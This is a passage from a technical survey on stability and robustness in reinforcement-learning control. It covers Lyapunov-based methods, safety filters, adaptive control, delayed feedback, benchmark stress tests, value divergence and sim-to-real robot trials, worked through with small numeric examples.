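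These methods encourage stability but do not prove it. The learned L still rose at some states on the pendulum's simulated trajectories, though at fewer than with two earlier Lyapunov methods. Even if L had fallen at every recorded step, the result would cover only those steps. Early in training, L is as unreliable as the policy, so it offers little protection when a real machine would need it most.

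The parameter μ causes a further difficulty because it requires the function to fall by a fixed amount at each step, which a function that is never negative cannot do forever. Even a policy that halves the error at each step, and so never quite reaches the target, will eventually fail this requirement. The paper therefore uses μ in training and proposes checking stability without it. It acknowledges that the algorithms lack theoretical support, that they were tested only in simulation, and that β and μ had to be tuned by hand.

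### Starting from a control Lyapunov function

A *control Lyapunov function* W is defined for the system itself, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function is defined for the system under one policy. W is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and at every other state at least one available action makes W decrease. An engineer who has such a function can impose it on the agent as a constraint.

Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, do this at every step. The agent chooses its action and the critic's weights together, so as to satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible under four conditions:

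- At the current state, the new critic's value must not exceed the old critic's value.
- At the predicted next state, the critic's value must be at least W.
- Over the step, the critic's value must fall by at least half of what W's known rate of decrease would give.
- The critic's value must stay between two functions that increase with the distance from the target.

The first three conditions allow small tolerances. Together, the four conditions make the critic a Lyapunov function that the agent may reshape as it learns. The first condition also removes the danger of switching policies, because an update can raise the critic's value only slightly. The agent always has an acceptable choice, because if it finds nothing better, it can set the critic equal to W and use the stabilising policy derived from W.

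The theorem gives *practical stability*. If the agent acts often enough, the state moves from any chosen starting distance to within a chosen smaller distance of the target and stays there. The proof assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion and W, and that the critic can reproduce W exactly.

In simulation, the agent controlled a system with three state variables and two inputs. From most starting states, it cut the total cost by 20–40% compared with the policy derived from W. It used less effort and approached the target more slowly. The stability came from W rather than from learning.

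#### Putting the function in the reward

The reward can also include W, which is easier to combine with standard algorithms. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) adds W(s') − W(s) to the cost of each step, so the cost is higher when W rises and lower when it falls.

Take s' = 2s + a with cost s² + a² and a discount factor of 0, so that only the present step counts. Without W, the best action is to do nothing, and the error doubles. With W = 3s², the agent minimises

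3(2s + a)² + a²,

because the remaining terms do not depend on a. The minimum is at a = −1.5s, the policy that halves the error. The agent looks no further than one step ahead, but W stands in for the later costs.

The size of W matters as well as its shape. With W = 0.5s² and the same discount factor, the best policy is about a = −0.67s, and the error grows by a third at each step. Even this W helps somewhat, because it lowers the discount factor above which the optimal policy is stable from 1/3 to 0.2. A lemma in the paper guarantees a stable optimal policy for every discount factor if, at each state, some action lowers W by at least the cost of the step. To meet this condition in the example, W must be at least 4.24s², which is the optimal undiscounted cost.

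Westenbroek and colleagues tested the idea on two physical machines, with a discount factor of 0. One, a four-legged robot called the Unitree A1, had a controller that worked but followed commanded speeds poorly. They derived W from a simplified linear model, and five minutes of data significantly improved the tracking. When they attached a load weighing a third as much as the robot, one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third.

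The other machine was a cart that has to swing up a pole. A policy trained in simulation had not transferred well to it, so they used that policy's value function as W and trained a small correction. The cart completed the swing-up after training on data from one 10-second run. After another run, it could also recover from several pushes.

These are very small amounts of data for physical machines. But the stability theorem covers only policies close enough to optimal for the new cost, in a noise-free system with a single target state. It does not cover the policies the agent tries while learning. The method also helps only if W is a reasonable guess for the real system, which requires a model that captures the system's main features.

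### Safety filters

A safety filter works on the actions and leaves the learning algorithm alone. It relies on a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or positive in the permitted set and negative outside it. At each step the filter requires

h(s') ≥ ρh(s),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it then stays there. The function h qualifies only if every permitted state has an action that meets this condition. When the policy's action fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that meets it.

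In the earlier example with a wall at s = −0.3, the policy a = −2.5s took the state from 0.8 to −0.4, through the wall. With h = s + 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the filter changes the action from −2 to −1.35, and the state moves to 0.25 instead.

A system can stay within its permitted set without converging. Under the policy a = −0.9s, a state that starts at 0.8 moves away from the wall and grows without bound, and the filter never intervenes. A filter can even prevent convergence. If a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a pillar, the filter slows it more and more as it nears the pillar, until it stops safely in front of the pillar and never reaches the goal. Convergence therefore needs a separate proof that includes the filter in the closed loop.

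A filter that runs on the robot also needs accurate estimates of the robot's state, which noisy sensors may not provide. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use the filter during training in a simulator and penalise the policy whenever the filter intervenes. The aim is a policy that no longer needs the filter. They first tested this on a point that has to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

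| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection. It probably never learned to avoid mistakes because the filter corrected them without penalizing it. With the filter off, the combined method did only slightly better than the penalty alone, and the difference could be due to chance over 1,000 layouts. The combined method's advantage was clearer when random disturbances affected the motion (91.7% against 87.6%). It also learned faster and avoided collisions during training. Switching off the filter raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a reason to keep the filter running wherever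 the sensors allow it.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the robot without a filter or further training. When they commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed velocity and avoided it. The robot also climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high. With a policy trained without the filter and penalty, it caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. The paper presents these trials as demonstrations and gives no success rate.

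The supporting theorem treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the chosen velocity. It allows h to fall slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the time step shrinks. It does not cover the legs that have to produce the velocity, so the robot could avoid every obstacle and still fall over. It also does not cover a policy that runs without the filter.

### An adaptive controller under the learned policy

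If a machine changes after training, the agent may not have to relearn its whole policy. *Adaptive control* retunes a few parameters in a controller while the machine runs. In the version Vernade and colleagues describe, the engineer specifies a reference model of how the system should respond, and the controller adjusts itself to bring the real response closer to the model's.

Suppose the controller applies a = −ks with k = 1.5, and the reference model halves the error at each step. The coefficient g in s' = gs + a then jumps from 2 to 2.7, so that the error would grow by 20% per step if k stayed the same. After each step, let the controller add

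s · e / (1 + s²)

to k, where e is the gap between the actual next state and 0.5s. From s = 1, the state moves through 1.2, 1.02, 0.66 and 0.37 towards zero, while k rises to about 2.16. The ideal value is 2.2, but near the target the gaps become too small to correct k any further.

The controller stabilised the system without finding the exact value of g, so it needs no random exploration. Vernade and colleagues consider this a notable achievement of the field, since many adaptive controllers track their targets well without persistent excitation. The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error to the squared errors in the controller's parameters. The proof assumes that some setting of these parameters would reproduce the reference model exactly, and that the engineer knows which direction each action pushes the system. In discrete time, the updates usually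 must also be small.

Vernade and colleagues combined this with reinforcement learning on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. The SAC policy chooses a desired angle for each joint, and a lower-level controller computes the torque to reach it. They trained the policy for a million steps and then froze it. After another 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might.

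After the change, a SAC policy that set the joint torques directly lost much of its performance. Having the policy choose joint angles instead, with a low-level controller whose parameters were fixed, helped only slightly. When the controller adapted, the joints responded much as they had before the change, and the frozen policy worked well again.

The proof for linear systems does not apply to this experiment. The runner's contacts with the ground are far from linear, so Vernade and colleagues had to restart the reference model from the real state at every step, which removes the guarantee. They also needed an update size of only 10⁻⁷ to prevent instability. The test favoured the controller, because it changed the damping and the controller adapted only the number that offsets damping. They did not compare the controller with a SAC policy that keeps learning. Adaptation can also fail in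 service, as in 1967, when an adaptive controller contributed to the crash of an X-15 rocket plane.

### Do the guarantees assume what learning was meant to supply?

Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they lack an accurate model or a Lyapunov function. But the methods with the strongest guarantees require one or both of these, or a policy that already works, and an engineer who has all three may not need reinforcement learning.

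Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning can stabilise a system only if a stabilising policy exists, in which case a control Lyapunov function also exists. This is true but does not help much in practice, because the theorem provides no method for computing the function.

*On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya, 2022) offers a better method because its agent needs only a stabilising backup policy, which engineers can often design even when they cannot find a Lyapunov function. The agent learns in small steps and checks at each one whether the critic's value has fallen by at least a set amount. It keeps learning if the value has fallen enough, and otherwise applies the backup policy and looks for new critic weights with which the value falls under that policy and is no higher than before.

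The paper's theorem guarantees that the state reaches a small region around the target, provided the agent acts often enough and the critic can represent a suitable Lyapunov function. Nobody has to know which function that is. The search for new weights still uses the equations of motion, although the paper outlines an extension to equations with unknown constants.

This weakens the objection considerably, because stabilising a system takes much less knowledge than controlling it well. In the system s' = 2s + a, any k between 1 and 3 stabilises the target, but only k ≈ 1.62 minimises the undiscounted cost. An engineer can supply a crude policy and let learning improve it, as in the experiment that reduced the cost by 20–40%. The objection remains stronger for a humanoid, whose backup policy would probably come from reinforcement learning in a simulator and have no stability proof.

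Keeping a live system stable during learning requires some prior knowledge of the system, and claims to do without it deserve suspicion. Osinenko and colleagues describe a published claim that model-free corrections helped make an actor-critic controller stabilising. Later work refuted that claim with a counterexample.

Suppose a system follows s' = 2s + ba, where s is the state and a is the motor's action, limited to between −1 and 1. The agent does not know whether b is 1 or −1. At s = 0.9, it must keep the next state below 1, because from 1 or above the motor can never bring the state back toward 0. This requires an action below −0.8 if b = 1, but above 0.8 if b = −1. No action works in both cases, so no algorithm can guarantee recovery from that state without prior knowledge of b.

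## Simulated stress tests and repeated training runs

Most learned policies come without a stability proof, so researchers test them in simulators, where they can change one condition at a time, such as the delay of a sensor, and a fall does no damage. They can also repeat the whole training process to see whether it usually produces a good policy or did so by luck.

### The Real-World RL suite

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, including delays, limited data, safety constraints and *non-stationarity* (change over time in the system, its surroundings or its users). They also objected to judging agents by average return alone, because operators often care more about the worst case.

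A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, turned eight of the nine challenges into simulated tests and released them as the Real-World RL suite. They left out the ninth, explainability, which is hard to measure. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, for 30,000 episodes per run. A *seed* fixes the random numbers in a run, including the network's initial weights.

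Delays of up to 20 steps in the observations or the actions lowered the scores of both algorithms by similar amounts. With either kind of delay, the system receives an action chosen for an older state. Delayed rewards did less harm, and on most tasks the scores dropped clearly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. A late reward makes learning harder but adds no delay to the closed loop.

Faulty sensors also lowered the scores. At low fault levels, sensors that stuck at their last reading lowered scores less than sensors that dropped to zero, presumably because the last reading is usually closer to the true value. Adding up to 100 inputs of pure noise had little effect on the final score in three of the four tasks.

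Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested trained D4PG policies after changing one physical property of the simulation at a time, such as the length of a pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. They then varied one such property between episodes during training, a simple form of domain randomisation, and found that wider ranges slowed learning.

The last test combined the disturbances, which were also present during training. In the easy version, observations and actions each arrived three steps late and carried noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rewards arrived ten steps late, sensors occasionally failed for one step, and the pole's length varied by up to 10%. The table gives D4PG's average scores out of 1,000.

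| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Each mild disturbance on its own left the scores close to the best. Combining them did more harm partly because delays add up. With three steps of sensing delay and three of actuation delay, each action responds to a state six steps old. A policy can therefore pass tests that vary one condition at a time and still fail when several mild disturbances coincide. Newer algorithms handle some of these conditions far better, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

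The four-legged robot lost the least performance, although it has more joints than the walker. It was also less affected than the cart or the walker when the agent had to repeat each action for several steps, as it might on a slow computer. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the robot's inherently more stable body.

### What one step of delay does

The system s' = 2s + a shows why delay is so harmful. If the policy a = −ks sees the current state, any k between 1 and 3 stabilises the target. Now suppose that the policy sees each state one step late. Writing s₀ for the current state, s₋₁ for the previous one and s₁ for the next,

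s₁ = 2s₀ − ks₋₁.

With k = 1.5, if the last two states were both 1, the next four are 0.5, −0.5, −1.75 and −2.75. The policy keeps pushing the state down after it has crossed zero because the policy's input is still positive.

No other k works either. The error grows or shrinks by factors λ that satisfy λ² − 2λ + k = 0. The two solutions add up to 2 for every k, so they cannot both be smaller than 1 in magnitude. In the borderline case k = 1, both equal 1 and the error generally grows by a constant amount per step.

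The agent can repair this by remembering its last action, a₋₁. Since it knows the dynamics, it can work out the current state as 2s₋₁ + a₋₁ and apply the old policy to that:

a₀ = −1.5(2s₋₁ + a₋₁) = −3s₋₁ − 1.5a₋₁.

The error then halves at every step, as it did without the delay. For a delay of several steps, the agent needs the latest observed state and every action it has taken since.

Even with this repair, the delay leaves the agent more sensitive to disturbances and model errors. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts at each step and the agent observes it one step late, the long-run error can reach 0.5 instead of 0.2. Without the delay, the policy a = −1.5s remains stable for a true coefficient of up to 2.5 when the agent's model uses 2. One step of delay lowers that limit to 2.2, and five steps lower it to at most 2.01 because the agent must predict five doublings in a row.

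### Longer and varying delays

In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) used the algorithm SAC to test how much remembering past actions helps an agent on six simulated tasks with delayed feedback. On a pendulum task with a delay of five steps, an agent that ignored the delay scored 32 and one that remembered its actions scored 936, compared with 964 without a delay. With a delay of 20 steps, the agent that remembered its actions scored only 341.

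The reason is that the agent has to learn so many cases. If an action can take ten values, remembering 20 actions multiplies the number of possible inputs by 10²⁰. But many of these inputs lead to the same current state. In the example, an old state of 1 followed by the action −1 and an old state of 0 followed by the action 1 both lead to a current state of 1. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a system without randomness, an agent can merge such cases and still find an optimal policy.

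The practical method, D²HPG, waits until the late observations arrive and matches each recorded action with the state in which the agent took it. It trains an ordinary policy on these corrected records and aligns the delayed policy with the ordinary one. The table gives scores for the simulated half-cheetah, which scores 8,608 when observations are not delayed.

| Agent | 5 steps late | 10 steps late | 20 steps late |
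|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Remembers its actions | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

These scores are averages over all of training, so they combine the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. The advantage also shrinks when the system is random. With ten steps of delay and action noise equal to 10% of full power, D²HPG lost between 16% and 35% of its score across five tasks.

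Some other methods predict the current state one step at a time, and their errors accumulate. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives a bound on this accumulation. If each prediction adds an error of up to ε, and one step of the dynamics can magnify a difference by a factor L, the total after Δ steps is at most

(1 + L + L² + … + L^(Δ−1)) · ε.

For L = 2 and eight steps, this is 255ε. For L = 0.5 it never exceeds 2ε, so a delay matters much less for a system that settles by itself. The paper's remedy is a network that predicts all the missing states at once. On a scale where random actions score 0 and SAC without delay scores 1, an agent with this network scored 0.42, 0.68 and 0.64 on three tasks with a 32-step delay, and 0.41, 0.20 and 0.40 with a 128-step delay.

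A varying delay can be worse than a long, constant one. BPQL, a method that stores past actions, scored 0.87 on a one-legged hopper with a constant delay of eight steps, but only 0.20 when the delay varied randomly between one and eight steps. The agent with the direct forecast scored 0.77 with the constant delay and 0.86 with the random one. The forecast had an advantage because the researchers had trained it beforehand on recordings without delays. Even so, a test at the longest expected delay does not cover a network connection whose delay fluctuates. Lee and colleagues also name random delays as a limitation of their method.

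### Whether training included the disturbance

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb the observations, actions, rewards or dynamics. It separates disturbances present during training from those that first appear in the test. On the half-cheetah task, noise in the observations or actions quickly lowered the scores of standard algorithms, with especially large drops when the noise was new to the policy.

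Training with disturbances sometimes improves performance. In tests on a two-legged walker with safety constraints, the PCRPO algorithm did better with disturbances than without them. But OMPO, an algorithm designed to handle changing dynamics, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied, even though it was trained with these changes.

### How fast nearby trajectories separate

A score shows how well a policy did, but it does not show whether the closed loop corrects small errors. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures this directly. Despite the name, it is a different tool from a Lyapunov function. Start two copies of the closed loop a tiny distance apart, let both run for t steps, and compute

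λ = (1/t) · ln(final distance / initial distance).

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average change per step in the logarithm of the distance between two trajectories, in the direction that grows fastest, as the initial distance becomes very small and the run very long. If the policy halves every error at each step, the exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If errors grow by 10% per step, it is about +0.1. When the largest exponent is positive but the sum of the exponents in all directions is negative, the system is usually *chaotic*, meaning that nearby trajectories separate quickly but stay within a bounded region.

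Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for policies from three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. They trained three policies per algorithm and task, and ran each for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. On the simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, which are desirable in a policy that holds a pole upright, while Dreamer V3 produced small positive ones. On the walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. In one example, changing a walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees visibly changed its motion after about 50 steps.

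A chaotic agent could still score well. Dreamer V3's largest exponent was 0.169, a rate at which a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 55 steps. This was on a task where a walker only had to stand, and Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of 1,000.

A positive exponent rules out both asymptotic stability at a fixed posture and orbital stability of a regular gait, because either would keep nearby trajectories close together. Young and Pugeault conclude that nobody can guarantee stability for these complex tasks. Their conclusion is right for predicting the robot's exact motion but too strong for keeping it upright, which only requires the state to stay within some bounded set. They also found cases where a tiny initial change greatly reduced the total reward, so a policy with a good average score can still do badly in some runs.

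To remedy this, they had Dreamer V3 predict three possible futures from the same state and penalised the policy when the predictions differed. They then compared the exponents and, in a separate test, added noise to the observations.

| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Score with noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | not reported |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | better |
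| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | better |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | similar |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | better |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | better |
| Half-cheetah | 0.034 | 0.028 | similar |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks, but the changes do not match the noise results. The standing walker had the largest drop in exponent and performed no better under noise, while the swing-up policy improved under noise although its exponent rose. With only three policies per task, some of this could be chance. The exponent also describes the effect of one very small error, whereas a noisy sensor adds a larger error at every step.

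### Attacks on observations

Random noise partly cancels out over time, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the same way. Suppose the policy a = −1.5s receives a reading that is wrong by e, so that

s' = 0.5s − 1.5e.

If e is random, independent from step to step and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the state typically stays within about 0.1 of the target. An attacker who holds e at 0.1 uses errors no larger than these but drives the state towards −0.3, about three times the typical deviation.

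Neural networks have many inputs, which gives an attacker more values to alter. The *fast gradient sign method* calculates how each input affects the policy's choice and shifts every input by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Young and Pugeault summarise early work on such attacks. Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that small changes of this kind to every observation are enough to degrade a trained policy. Others attacked less often, waiting for critical moments, such as when the best available action was much better than the worst.

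The attacker can also be a language model. In a *Robust Gymnasium* experiment, a language model received a description of the task and the state and reward of a simulated four-legged robot, then gave the policy a false state. Its attacks lowered the score more than random errors drawn from the same range, and attacking every 100 steps lowered it more than attacking every 500.

These experiments establish that harmful inputs exist close to ordinary ones, but not how often they would occur without an attacker. To exploit them, an attacker would first need access to the robot's sensors or data. Even so, the worst case within a sensor's error range is a better guide to safety than the average.

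### When value estimates diverge

*Learning stability* concerns the training itself, whereas the discussion so far has covered fixed policies or performance after training. Its best-known failure is a value estimate that grows without bound.

This can happen when an algorithm combines three common ingredients. *Bootstrapping* means updating one value estimate using another. *Function approximation* means that different states share adjustable weights, as in a neural network. *Off-policy data* come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, so some states may appear in the data far more often than they would under the evaluated policy.

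A system with two states is enough to show the problem. State A always leads to state B, after which the episode ends, and all rewards are zero. The correct value of both states is therefore zero. Suppose the algorithm estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w, with a single shared weight w. With γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w. An update that moves w a tenth of the way from w to its target gives

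w + 0.1(1.8w − w) = 1.08w.

If the data contain only steps from A, the estimate grows by 8% with each update and is about 2,200 times its initial size after 100 updates. Raising w to improve A's estimate also raises B's, which raises the target again.

Removing any one ingredient prevents this:

- If the algorithm also updates B each time, as it would with data from complete episodes, B's target of zero pulls w down by 40% per round, which outweighs the 8%.
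- If A's target is the observed total reward, which is zero, w shrinks.
- If each state has its own entry in a table, changing A's value does not change B's.

In *SCQ*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded divergence in a modern algorithm trained to move an object with a simulated robot hand, using recorded demonstrations and new experience. In five runs with the standard method, the critic's error grew without limit after about 38,000 steps, and the success rate stayed at zero for the rest of the million steps. With their modified method, the critic remained stable and the success rate reached about 76%.

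Wu and colleagues trace the divergence to a bonus that SAC and related methods give for random actions. The bonus is −ln p, where p is the probability density of the chosen action, so it is negative when the density exceeds 1. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, p is about 4 at the centre and the bonus is −1.4. Wu and colleagues argue that these penalties push the policy away from the actions it is most likely to choose, so the critic has to evaluate new actions, which changes the policy again. In the failed runs, nearly half of the bonuses were negative shortly before the divergence. They replace it with a bonus that stays between zero and a fixed maximum.

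The two sets of runs also had different targets for the amount of randomness, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. A cleaner test on three other tasks changed only the negative bonuses, replacing them with zero, and the average success rate during training rose from 0.49 to 0.53. With the full replacement, it reached 0.58. The effect is in the expected direction on all three tasks but much smaller than the jump from 0% to 76%.

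Another remedy is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range. When Wu and colleagues removed it from the critic, the average success rate on the three tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.46. They also prove that their value updates converge when the policy is fixed and the calculations are exact, but the proof does not cover neural networks during training.

### Differences between training runs

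Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a simulated arm had to complete a series of kitchen tasks. RLPD, an established method, had an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.58. Because success rates must lie between 0 and 1, these figures are possible only if there were three runs, one that always succeeded and two that always failed, so the average describes none of the three policies. All runs of Wu and colleagues' own method succeeded on this task.

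Researchers usually report results from three to five random seeds, which is too few to rule out frequent failures. If 20% of training runs fail, all five runs in a set will still succeed 33% of the time. Five successes out of five show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of runs fail. To lower that limit to 5%, researchers would need about 59 runs without a failure.

How much the variation between seeds matters depends on how the agent is used. A manufacturer that trains ten policies, tests them all and installs the best one as a frozen policy can tolerate many failed runs. An agent that keeps learning on a machine gets only one run, so the variation between seeds is a risk in the product itself.

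### Good policies that collapse

A policy can also perform well and then get worse as training continues. Wu and colleagues report that Cal-QL, a method that starts from recorded data and continues with new experience, collapsed mid-training. It ended with a success rate of zero on all six of their object-moving and kitchen tasks, while their own method ended between 0.95 and 1. They consider the lack of layer normalisation in Cal-QL's critic a plausible cause, but they did not test this by adding it.

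A small update can make the closed loop unstable when a policy is already close to the stability limit. In the system s' = 2s + a with γ = 0.35, the optimal policy is about a = −1.04s, which shrinks the error by 4% per step. If an update lowers the gain by 0.05, the error grows by about 1% per step. The discounted cost rises by only 0.3%, so an algorithm that monitors this cost would be unlikely to detect the instability.

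Chaos can make the problem worse. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that the return may stop varying smoothly with the policy's weights once the largest Lyapunov exponent exceeds −ln γ. A single update can then change the reward abruptly. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.01, and the average exponent of the ordinary Dreamer V3 policies was above it on all seven tasks.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured instability late in training by counting the episodes after convergence that scored clearly below the best agent's final level. The measure is useful, but their results are reported inconsistently. They write in one place that DMPO was less stable than D4PG on most tasks and in their conclusion that it was more stable, so their comparison doesn't show which is more stable.

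The simplest protection is to save the policy regularly and return to an earlier copy if performance drops. Developers of language models face similar collapses during training. On a live machine, however, a test has to detect the drop before the machine falls, and in the example above a test of the discounted cost would detect it too late.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity while its value estimates stay finite. This can happen when neurons stop responding to their inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x − 0.5) for inputs x between 0 and 1, and one oversized update changes this to max(0, x − 2). The neuron now outputs zero for every input, and small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so there is no gradient to help it recover.

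In the experiment by Nikishin and colleagues described earlier, the network could no longer make full use of good data that arrived after the excessive early updates. They address this by periodically resetting the network's last layers and retraining them on the stored data. Performance drops after each reset, so a working robot would have to keep using a saved policy until the new one caught up.

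Researchers can distinguish loss of plasticity from other failures by training a fresh network on the same stored data. If only the fresh network learns, the old one has lost plasticity. If both fail, the data or the algorithm is a more likely cause. Resetting a network will not help for long if the algorithm makes its value estimates diverge again. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that unstable value estimates were the main problem in their hardest settings, which is a reason to check for divergence first.

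### From simulated failures to failure rates

Simulation is good at identifying causes. Researchers can run the same policy twice from the same state with the same random numbers, changing only the control delay. If the robot falls in one run and stays up in the other, the change in delay caused the difference. On a physical robot, the battery, floor and temperature would also change slightly between runs.

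A robot's failure rate in service depends on how often each condition occurs there, which cannot be learned from a simulator. Suppose a warehouse robot falls in 20% of simulated episodes with a long delay and in 0.1% of the others. To estimate how often it will fall in the warehouse, engineers need records of how often long delays occur there.

More simulated episodes make the 20% and 0.1% estimates more precise, but not the estimate of the share of long delays. They also give no information about conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as a worn gear or a wet floor.

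## Trials on physical robots

Trials on a real robot include the conditions that a simulator leaves out. They are slow and can break the robot, so researchers usually run tens of them, compared with thousands in simulation. Researchers train most of the policies they test in simulation, so these policies face the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between the simulator and the real robot.

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) measured the effect of this gap on a laboratory cart that balances a pole. They used the same algorithm to train one policy in a detailed model of the apparatus and another in a simplified linear model without friction. Both policies balanced the pole in simulation, even when the second ran in the detailed model.

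On the real cart, the policy from the simplified model failed in three of five runs, dropping the pole or running off the track after 4 to 30 seconds. In the other two, the pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pole and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, although training had stopped any attempt in which the tilt reached 11.5 degrees. Xu and Tran tested only one policy per model, so part of the difference could come from the random seed.

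### Preparing a policy for the machine

*Domain randomisation* varies the physics of the simulator during training, so that the policy has to work on a range of machines. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it in *ReLoco* for the Tiangong 3.0, a 1.70 m, 64.5 kg humanoid. They varied the mass of the robot's base by up to 3 kg, the mass of its limbs by up to 20%, its centre of mass by up to 3 cm, the bounciness of contacts and the delay of motor commands. They also changed the simulated robot's speed abruptly every 15 to 20 seconds, by up to 5 m/s forwards or backwards, which often knocked it over.

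The one-number example shows why it is harder for one policy to stabilise machines that vary widely. Suppose the coefficient g in s' = gs + a lies between 1.2 and 2.8, depending on the machine. The policy a = −2s stabilises all these machines, but at either end of the range it removes only 20% of the error per step. If g can lie anywhere between 1 and 3.5, no policy of the form a = −ks works for every machine, because k would have to be below 2 for some and above 2.5 for others.

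If the training range is too narrow, it may not cover the robot that the policy is deployed on. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports six racing-drone flights, five of them successful. The one crash involved a drone whose camera was mounted at a position or angle outside the training range. The five successful flights used another drone, whose camera was within the range.

*Observation history* can remove the need for a compromise. After one step from s to s', an agent that remembers its last state and action can calculate g = (s' − a)/s and then choose the action that halves the error. If its sensors are noisy, it needs several steps to estimate g well. A neural network that reads recent observations can be trained to do something similar without further changes to its weights. Xu and Tran cite earlier work that trained such a network in a crude but randomised simulator and successfully transferred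 it to a real robot.

*Online adaptation* changes the controller itself while the machine runs, as in the adaptive controllers described earlier. It is less common in practice. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), learned drone controllers usually stay fixed in use, which limits how well they cope with changing conditions.

The simulator also needs a good *actuator model*, a description of how the motors respond to commands. The policy that Fu and colleagues trained does not set torques directly. It chooses a target angle for each joint 50 times a second, and a simpler controller computes

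torque = K_p · (target angle − angle) − K_d · joint speed.

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. A real motor follows this formula only roughly, so Fu and colleagues identified the dynamics of the robot and its motors with an existing method, PACE, and randomised the parameters around the identified values. *Zero-Shot Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for Tower Crane System* relies mainly on a detailed model of the crane.

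The robot can also correct motor errors as they happen. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post by the humanoid maker Figure, describes a torque controller that measures and corrects the motors' output thousands of times a second.

### Shaking, heat and delay

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid changes in action to earn more reward. A simulated motor may follow these changes perfectly, but a real one lags behind and shakes the robot. Sensor noise makes the problem worse. Under the policy a = −1.5s, a change of 0.1 in the sensor reading s changes the action a by 0.15 in magnitude, and under a = −2.5s by 0.25. Such oscillation can wear out parts and greatly shorten their life, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions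 from Preceding States* (2026).

A policy that works in simulation can fail on a physical robot. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to move its hand to a target. With the standard algorithm PPO, the hand came within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of simulated attempts and 2.8% of real ones. The reported margins of error are consistent with one success in 36 real attempts. In simulation, this policy's actions oscillated about 40 times as much as those of smoothed policies, by the paper's measure, so oscillation is a plausible cause of the failure. Differences between the simulator and the real arm may also have contributed.

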